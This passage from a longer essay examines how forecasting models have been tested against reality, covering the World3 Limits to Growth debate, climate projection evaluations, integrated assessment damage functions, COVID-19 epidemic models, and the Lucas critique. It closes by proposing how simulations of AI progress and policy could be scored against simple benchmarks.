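MacNeil also reports the MIT team's reply, that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once somebody adds "exponential technologies". The reply is correct, but it applies in reverse to World3. Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, said in testimony that the designers "load their case" by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology advanced, if at all, in steps. (An encyclopedia entry, *The Limits to Growth*, quotes the testimony.)

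Each side had therefore put its answer to the disputed question into its equations. The MIT team considered technology "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", and did not believe it would advance fast enough by itself. The Sussex group pointed to technology's past record, but some of its examples now look too optimistic, such as its view that it was reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within thirty years. The rerun established that the dispute was largely about rates of improvement, which researchers can measure, but it could not show which side was right about technology.

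### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 paper subtitled *Measurement Without Data*. He complained, as MacNeil quotes him, that without an accurate model the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision". A computer will calculate the population of 2060 to several digits even if half its inputs are guesses.

Julien and Freeman trace World3's ratio of three units of industrial capital to one of output to an American study, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found values between two and eight even among the most industrialised countries. They add that the model's 14-year average lifetime for this capital came from a single year's data, which partly reflected tax rules about depreciation. The model also assumed constant returns in industry but diminishing returns in farming and mining. Julien and Freeman summed up the result as "Malthus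 in, Malthus out", after Thomas Malthus, who had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply.

The lifetime of capital had a large effect. In the example above, raising it from 14 to 21 years cuts the amount that wears out from 21.4 units to 14.3, so capital grows 5.2 per cent a year instead of 2.9. The designers found that a lifetime of 21 years would have made the model collapse in 1970. Since the world had not collapsed, they concluded that 14 was probably about right.

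This reasoning is circular. The absence of a collapse in 1970 is evidence against a 21-year lifetime for capital only if the rest of the model is correct. Someone who doubted the model could equally have concluded that capital lasts 21 years and that the collapse mechanism is wrong.

Another of the Sussex group's tests was less fair. They ran Forrester's model backwards and got a larger population in 1880 than in the 1970s. Running a model backwards can magnify tiny errors, so a sound model could fail such a test. For example, if the effect of a disturbance fades by 10 per cent a year, tracing it back over 90 years multiplies any error about 13,000 times.

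*The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) is a long response to Nordhaus. Turner defends World3 on technical grounds against a later paper by Nordhaus, arguing that Nordhaus judged equations in isolation and ignored the feedbacks between them. This is a reasonable objection to some tests. An equation may describe how income affects births when food and crowding stay the same, whereas in data from real countries all of them change together, so the equation and the data can differ without either being wrong. But the defence doesn't justify a constant that lacks evidence, because connecting a guess to other equations doesn't make it better founded.

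### Tendencies or predictions

The MIT team had a more general answer to complaints about the numbers. *The Limits to Growth* warned that its graphs showed only the system's "behavioural tendencies", not exact predictions. On this view, it hardly matters whether industry peaks in 2015 or 2040, as long as the world tends to overshoot and collapse.

Calling collapse a tendency of the system makes the claim easier to defend if a predicted date is wrong, but harder to defend if a changed assumption prevents the collapse, because a tendency should appear with any reasonable set of numbers. The designers believed that it would, and wrote that they did not expect further revisions to alter their broad conclusions substantially. The Sussex rerun counts directly against that belief. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that other critics also reached very different conclusions by substituting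 assumptions they considered equally plausible.

The modellers also wanted governments to act on their results. Hayes notes that Forrester recommended to a congressional committee reducing investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Advice with such painful consequences needs more support than a modelled tendency that depends on disputed numbers. In the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

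### A model that assumed substitution

Resources for the Future built its own model in the same years, on nearly opposite assumptions. A US government commission on population growth gave a team led by the economist Ronald Ridker about a year to study how a larger population would affect the country's resources and environment. The model divided the American economy into 185 industries and calculated what they would buy from one another, what resources they would use, and how much pollution they would cause.

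In the institute's model, resource depletion had no effect on the economy. Industries could go on using a mineral after its reserves had run out. The modellers could raise prices themselves, but prices did not respond to scarcity. *Limits to the growth debate*, published in the institute's magazine *Resources* four years after *The Limits to Growth*, criticised the MIT study for neglecting prices, though the institute's own model had also left out the effect of scarcity on them.

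Donella Meadows and Jennifer Robinson later analyzed this model. Meadows was hardly neutral, since she had helped write *The Limits to Growth*, but their way of sorting its conclusions would work for any simulation. They traced each conclusion to its origin and found four different sources.

Some conclusions were already in the forecasts the team fed into the model. The forecasts assumed that industry would smoothly replace scarce materials with abundant ones, that pollution control would improve, and that output per hour of work would rise by 2.5 per cent a year. They included no embargoes, droughts or depressions. Even the "low growth" scenarios kept the same growth in hourly output and slowed the economy only by shortening the working week, to 29 hours by 2000. Output per worker would still have grown by more than half in thirty years.

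The model also projected that, with high population and economic growth, the United States alone would use 206 million tons of copper between 1968 and 2020, two-thirds of the world's known reserves in 1970. It would also use more than one and a half times the world's known reserves of tungsten.

The economists who built the model then overruled part of this output. World reserves were too small for ten of the nineteen minerals they studied, but they argued that modest price rises would bring in further supplies of some and that industry would find substitutes for others. They saw "no serious reason" to expect mineral or fuel shortages to prevent the projected rise in living standards. This may well have been good judgement, since known reserves tend to grow when prices rise, but it contradicted the model, so the economists would deserve the credit if the optimistic forecast proved right.

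Finally, the commission used the model's results selectively. In the model, slower economic growth reduced resource use and pollution more than slower population growth did. The modellers reported this, although they were reluctant to recommend a slower economy. In its report to the president and Congress, the commission stressed the harm done by population growth and left out the comparison. Readers of that report could not have told which parts came from the model. Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion by separating GATE's outputs from its own expectations.

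Outsiders could also check World3 more easily than Ridker's model. Ridker's team ran no sensitivity tests and never published its equations, and a few years later it could not have repeated its own runs. The MIT team took more than two and a half years to publish World3's full documentation, which annoyed its critics, but Hayes could rebuild the model from it four decades later. This is partly why World3's questionable assumptions are better known.

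### Comparing World3 with what happened

MacNeil notes that *The Limits to Growth* projected a world population of 7 billion by 2002. The actual population that year was about 6.3 billion, and it reached 7 billion about eight years later. One of the Sussex critics had expected the MIT figures to be too low.

The model has done better in broader comparisons. Turner (2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original scenarios. The data closely matched the standard run but poorly matched the runs in which new technologies were added or the world stabilised. Turner's 2014 update again found that the standard run was the closest match.

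*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) is the most detailed test. It is a Harvard master's thesis whose author later published a journal version under the name Gaya Herrington. It compared data available in 2019 with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3: the standard run, a run with doubled resources, one with rapid technological progress, and a stabilised world. It covered ten variables, including population, food, pollution and industrial output. For each, Branderhorst measured the gap between scenario and data, the difference in their rates of change, and the typical size of the error over the whole period, scaled so that variables could be compared.

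The doubled-resources and technology scenarios fitted the data best, followed by the standard run, which Branderhorst had expected to come first. The stabilised world fitted worst. All four fitted fairly closely, which Branderhorst calls a testament to World3's accuracy. But the two best-fitting scenarios end very differently, one in a sharp collapse from pollution, including carbon dioxide, and the other in a moderate decline. For several variables, the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, and Branderhorst acknowledges that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

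The resource calculation above shows why we can learn so little from a close match. If use grows by 3 per cent a year from 1970, a world with enough of a resource for 250 years at the 1970 rate runs out in 2042, and a world with enough for 500 years runs out in 2064. Both use the same amount each year up to 2019, about 109 times the 1970 amount in total, so data on resource use up to then would fit both perfectly. Data that are equally likely under two scenarios don't change the odds between them. Similarly, a year of time-horizon measurements could hardly distinguish steady AI progress from accelerating progress.

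The table compares the main tests by how far the scenarios had separated when the data ended.

| Test | State of the scenarios by then | What the data could distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, data to 2000 | Runs with new policies or technologies from 1975 had left the standard run, which was still growing | Whether the world had changed course |
| Branderhorst, data available in 2019 | Several variables were still close together in all four | The stabilised world from the rest, but not a sharp decline from a moderate one |
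| Nebel and colleagues, model refitted to data | The collapse still lay in the coming decade | Which numbers best fit the period of growth |

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) repeatedly adjusted World3's parameters until its output matched the data better. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses, but most variables peak at a higher level and a few years later. This does not show that the collapse mechanism is right, because the refitting kept the equations that produce the collapse.

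The parameters for the lifetime of industrial capital were among those that changed most. The original designers had set that lifetime by noting that the world had not collapsed in 1970. If a model's structure stays the same and its peak moves each time it is refitted to new data, the model can remain consistent with growth for a long time. The forecast would be testable only if its makers stated beforehand how late the peak could come before they gave up the mechanism.

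The period in which the scenarios diverge has now begun. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), Bardi, a chemist who has long defended the model, suggests that one can start to read such models as predictions as the dates approach. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (early 2026) presents Berndt Warm's recalculation, which puts world industrial and food production near their peak and suggests that population may begin to decline around 2030. These claims are now specific enough to be proved wrong. A fall in output would not be enough to confirm them, however, because a recession, a war or a trade dispute can also reduce output. The same post attributes Europe's industrial decline partly to political mistakes and Chinese competition.

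Researchers could test the model's explanation for industrial decline without waiting for a peak. In the standard run, industry declines because obtaining resources takes a growing share of the economy's capital. If that share stayed flat while the best deposits ran down, it would count against the explanation, even if population and output still followed the model's curves. A sustained rise in the share would be better evidence for the explanation than another decade of population and output following the curves.

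## How climate, epidemic and economic models have been tested

A steady rise in the cost of obtaining resources would support World3's explanation of decline, but it could not prove the model true. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no model of a natural system can be proved true. Such systems are open, which means that influences from outside the model can affect them and modellers never know all the inputs. Several different models can also fit the same data.

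Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 400,000 have died of a new disease. If it kills 1 per cent of the people it infects, 100,000 have had it, but if it kills 0.5 per cent, 200,000 have. Both assumptions match the death count, but the first leaves three-quarters of the city still to be infected and the second only half. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with COVID-19. Several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of infected and immune people.

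A model can also fit the data because two of its errors cancel. If it doesn't fit, the fault could lie in the central idea or in any of the supporting assumptions. Hydrologists sometimes adjust a model to half of their data and test it on the rest, but Oreskes and colleagues observe that the test usually goes badly and the modellers then adjust the model again, which makes the second half part of the calibration. They also cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared forecasts with later events. None of the models predicted accurately, typically because the structure was wrong or because conditions changed unexpectedly.

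Oreskes and colleagues object to calling models "verified" or "validated", because readers take both words to mean "true". Their argument still allows a more modest kind of validation, which is checking whether a model is good enough for a stated use, although somebody has to decide what is good enough. Modellers can compare a model with data and with rival models, and can reasonably become more confident in it as it passes more tests of different kinds.

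### Separating wrong emissions from wrong physics

Climate scientists have found a way to narrow down the source of errors in projections of global temperature. A projection depends on the model's physics and on its forcings, which are changes in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. It can fail even if the physics is right, because physicists can't be expected to know how much coal people will burn in thirty years.

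*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. The paper counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

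They then calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the formula gives the warming that would accompany a doubling. The invented figures below show how this calculation distinguishes a wrong input from a wrong mechanism.

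| | Rise in forcing (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) | Implied warming for a doubling (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual climate | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.85 |
| Model A | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.85 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

Model A projected 50% more warming than occurred, but only because its designers overestimated the forcing. With the actual forcing, it would have projected 0.6 °C of warming. Model B got the temperature right by luck, since it would have projected 0.9 °C of warming with the actual forcing.

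In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three scenarios, and the one they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what happened. For each unit of forcing, the scenario therefore had roughly 21 per cent too much warming (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. More than half of the error came from the inputs.

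Several models from the early 1970s resembled Model B. They omitted the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors partly cancelled out, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned can happen. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the temperature never changes. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature alone but 0.41 after the adjustment for forcing.

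With the adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, up from 10. The average skill score stayed at 0.69, however, because the adjustment raised the scores of projections that had missed through bad luck but lowered the scores of those that had matched by good luck. Some of the increase from 10 may reflect wider margins of error, since scientists know past forcings less precisely than past temperatures.

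The early successes are impressive because "no change" was a plausible forecast in 1970, when many people thought the world had been cooling. For projections from the 1990s, extending the existing warming trend would have been a harder benchmark to beat. The method also assumes that temperature responds in proportion to forcing. That assumption doesn't hold if forcing levels off while the oceans are still warming, as in Hansen's lowest scenario, which failed the adjusted test.

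### The part of the climate model that nobody can check

Economists use integrated assessment models, which combine climate projections with models of the economy, to estimate how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does. These models need a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into lost output. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) complains that modellers make this function up because they have no theory or data to base it on.

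One well-known model, William Nordhaus's DICE, multiplies output by

1 / (1 + aT + bT²),

where T is the warming in degrees and a and b are constants. Pindyck points out that someone could just as well write T³ instead of T². Suppose a is zero and both versions lose about 1 per cent of output at 2 °C of warming. At 6 °C, the version with the square loses about 8 per cent and the version with the cube about 21. Studies of how weather affects harvests and incomes can't settle which is right, because they cover short periods and small changes in temperature.

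Drawing the constants at random doesn't help if nobody knows which distribution to draw them from, or whether the equation has the right form. Pindyck has shown that three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance can imply very different estimates of how much preventing it is worth. He argues that modellers have so much freedom that they can obtain almost any result they like and give a personal opinion "a veneer of scientific legitimacy".

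Defenders of these models reply that governments have to set a carbon tax somehow. Experts asked for advice would also use a model, if only in their heads, and it seems better to write that model down where others can criticise it. Pindyck would still rely on expert opinion, perhaps with a simple and transparent model, because he regards the equations in the large models as only their designers' opinions.

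The defenders are right that writing a model down exposes its assumptions, and this helped critics of *AI 2027*. But that is a better reason to publish the equations than to trust their results. A damage function is also no more credible for being attached to well-tested physics. Similarly, a model of AI and the economy might predict computing power accurately for years while its assumption about how superhuman research affects growth remains a guess.

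### Nine hundred inputs and a range that missed

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected the course of the COVID-19 epidemic using a model called CovidSim. The model simulates people who meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community, and may infect each other. The report helped persuade the British government to try to suppress the virus.

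Outside researchers later reproduced the report's results exactly, though only on one type of computer system. They then examined how uncertain those results were. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed these to 19, gave each a plausible range and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in simulated deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before patients start to isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contact.

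The model also magnified uncertainty. The inputs typically varied by about 20 per cent around their averages, but predicted deaths varied by 61 per cent in the stricter scenario and 39 per cent in the looser one. Report 9 had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

Even this wide range clearly fell short of the actual number of deaths in Britain. The looser scenario came closer but still fitted poorly. The researchers had held some important settings fixed, including how many people each patient infects at the start of the epidemic and how many new intensive-care cases per week trigger restrictions. The epidemic also seems to have started earlier than the model assumed. The range reflected only the inputs that the researchers varied, as in Tadepalli's model of an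 intelligence explosion.

The Imperial team had not claimed to forecast the death count, so it would be unfair to treat the mismatch as a failed prediction. The team's main message was that no single measure would be enough. Britain didn't follow either scenario exactly, so the mismatch can't show how much of the error came from the assumed policies and how much from the model.

### Scoring "what if" projections

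The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub later made that distinction easier to draw. It asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the hub published 14 rounds of projections, each covering three months to a year.

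Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the assumptions before the projections. They checked whether the actual value of each factor fell between the two levels chosen for it. For example, vaccination levels of 70 and 80 per cent would "bracket" an actual figure of 78. The scenarios bracketed the actual value for 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check. No suitable data existed for others, such as compliance with restrictions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* suggests choosing factors that can eventually be measured.

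The evaluators then scored the projections only for the scenario closest to reality, or for two scenarios when the data did not show which was closer. They stopped scoring once a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated made up half of infections. On average, such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection. Under these rules, only 31 per cent of all the projected scenario-weeks were scored.

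For each range that a team gave, the scoring rule adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome fell outside,

where α is the probability the team gave to a miss. Suppose a team is 80 per cent sure that admissions will be between 100 and 200, so α is 0.2. If the actual number is 230, the score is 100 + 10 × 30, or 400. A vaguer range of 50 to 300 would have scored 250, and an accurate one of 200 to 250 only 50. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster can't do well by being either falsely precise or hopelessly vague.

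Most teams were far too confident. The typical model's ranges should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes but contained about 40 per cent. The ranges in the hub's combined projection contained about 79 per cent, partly because the hub preserved disagreement between teams by averaging their probabilities rather than their estimates. If one team expects about 100 admissions and another about 200, averaging their estimates gives 150, which neither expects, while averaging their probabilities gives weight to both 100 and 200.

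The combined projection scored 46 per cent better for cases and 58 per cent better for deaths than a simple forecast that nothing would change. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but these could use much more recent data. It was poor at anticipating turning points and identified only 24 per cent of the periods when numbers were rising. Howerton and colleagues admit that choosing the best scenario afterwards favours the hub, because the rival forecasts each came in only one version.

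Good assumptions about a new variant did not always produce accurate projections. For the Delta variant, the range of scenarios included its actual infectiousness, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Immunity from vaccines faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour in early summer, when there were few cases. For the first Omicron wave, data from South Africa helped the designers choose good assumptions, and the projections were accurate.

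Howerton and colleagues suggest that a better test in future would be to rerun the original models with the assumptions that came true. This would show directly what each model would have projected with the right inputs, but teams would need to keep their old code working.

### When the projection changes the outcome

An epidemic model can help prevent the disaster it describes. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces how Report 9 may have done so. Two days after first discussing the report, the government's scientific advisers moved from listing options to recommending that schools close immediately, and the government changed its strategy. The report's graphs, which showed demand for intensive care far above the number of beds, may also have frightened members of the public into seeing fewer people.

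A model's accuracy can still be assessed when its projections influence policy. Suppose a model projects 100,000 deaths without a lockdown and 20,000 with one. The government orders a lockdown and 25,000 people die. That outcome should be compared with the projection of 20,000. Comparing it with 100,000 would make the model look four times too pessimistic, but that projection remains untested because it assumed there would be no lockdown.

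A projection's influence on individuals is harder to account for. Suppose only 15,000 people die because the public, alarmed by the projection, cuts contact by more than the lockdown requires. The model's figure for the effect of distancing would then be wrong, but possibly only because people saw the projection. Researchers would need separate measurements of contact, and even then they would struggle to tell how much of the change the projection had caused.

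van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that changing the course of an epidemic can itself count as a success for a model. That is reasonable if the aim was to save lives, but it should not count as accuracy. Otherwise a modeller could claim credit when a projected disaster happens and also when it doesn't. Forecasters who hope to influence AI policy face the same temptation. They can guard against it by publishing separate projections for what happens if governments act and if they don't.

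### Why past behaviour may not survive a new policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships from the past can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

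If people expect inflation of 2 per cent, unemployment might be 5 per cent in years when they are right and 4 per cent in years when inflation reaches 4 per cent. A statistician who looks at those years would find that each extra point of inflation cuts unemployment by half a point. This relationship fits the past perfectly, but it fails if the central bank relies on it and keeps inflation at 4 per cent permanently. People soon come to expect the higher inflation and demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

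Many economists responded by building structural models, which try to describe what households and firms want and how they form expectations, in the hope that these features stay the same when policy changes. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a leading model of this type on data it had not used. Its forecasts of inflation and growth were about as good as those of a purely statistical model and of the US central bank's staff, but all three sets of forecasts were very poor.

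This does not necessarily count against the structural model. If a central bank offsets every movement in inflation that it can foresee, only unforeseeable movements remain, and even a perfect model could not forecast them. A bad model might do equally badly, though, so Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasting in such a calm period is a poor way to judge models. The agent-based model of Austria's economy was also competitive with standard forecasts, but that result likewise does not show how well it would predict the effects of an unfamiliar policy.

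For AI, the Lucas critique applies most to simulations of regulation. Records from a period of voluntary safety testing may show that companies test less when a rival releases a system. But a law that requires six months of testing could change what companies count as a test, when they start counting the six months, and which country they work in. Someone who simulates the law therefore needs evidence about companies' aims as well as their past behavior.

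### What made these tests possible, and what AI simulations lack

Five conditions recur in these cases, and simulations of AI futures meet each of them only in part.

Modellers in these fields could keep testing their models against new outcomes. COVID-19 figures came in every week, and climate scientists had decades of temperature records, although they could observe only one planet. AI forecasters also have frequent data on test scores, revenue and product releases, but they have none on superintelligence or on how a government would respond to it.

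Evaluators could also test a model's inputs separately from its mechanism. Forecasters who use equations could do this now. Suppose a model predicts that research computing power will triple in a year and that AI's time horizon will double three times. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so the model implies 1.9 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of computing power. If computing power only doubles and the horizon doubles twice, the forecast horizon is twice the actual one, but the implied ratio of 1.9 is close to the actual 2. If computing power does triple and the horizon still doubles only twice, the actual ratio is 1.3 and the mechanism is probably at fault. The main obstacle is that AI companies rarely publish the inputs, which is why Whitfill and Wu had to estimate research computing. Tabletop exercises can seldom be tested this way, because few organisers record players' choices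 separately from the umpire's rulings.

AI forecasters meet the condition of archiving forecasts better than they meet the others. The AI Futures Project published dated predictions and code, so it and others could grade *AI 2027*. Games are recorded much less fully, and the umpires of Intelligence Rising completed forms for fewer than half of their games. AI forecasters could probably adapt the shared software that epidemiologists now have for collecting, combining and scoring projections, which is described in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*.

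Rival teams also forecast AI progress, but they answer different questions. One forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, another economic growth and a third the chance of an intelligence explosion. The COVID-19 hub gave every team the same scenarios, dates and quantities, so any difference between two projections had to come from the models. An AI hub could do the same with four scenarios, for instance fast or slow growth in computing power, each with or without a law on AI testing. It should include teams that expect slow progress.

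Comparison with a simple benchmark is the condition that AI simulations meet least often, though it takes very little effort. A forecast of faster-than-exponential progress should have to predict better than a steady trend, and a game meant to show how companies behave should have to predict better than the assumption that companies will repeat what they did last time. The table lists quantities on which forecasters could score their predictions within a year or two.

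| Quantity | What it would help to test | Benchmark to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the leading AI systems | Equations in which AI speeds up AI research | The current doubling time continues |
| Speed-up of programmers in randomised trials | The strength of the feedback loop | The result of the latest trial |
| Computing power and staff devoted to AI research | The inputs to those equations | Last year's growth rate |
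| Months between the leading company and its nearest rival | Feedback equations and race models | Today's gap |
| Length of safety testing before and after a rival's release | Race models and tabletop exercises | The company's average for recent releases |
| Days from a serious AI incident to a government's first formal action | Games with human or AI players | The average for earlier incidents |

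Games can supply forecasts for the last two rows. Before an expected release, organisers could have ten groups play the companies involved, record how long each group tests its system, and compare those times with how long the companies test theirs. The umpire would have little influence, because the forecast would come from the players' first decisions.

Forecasters should also state in advance which events would end the scoring. The COVID-19 evaluators stopped scoring when an unforeseen variant caused half of infections, a threshold that anyone could check. For an AI forecast, such an event might be a legal limit on training or a halving of chip supplies. Without such a rule, a forecaster whose prediction fails can nearly always blame some surprise.
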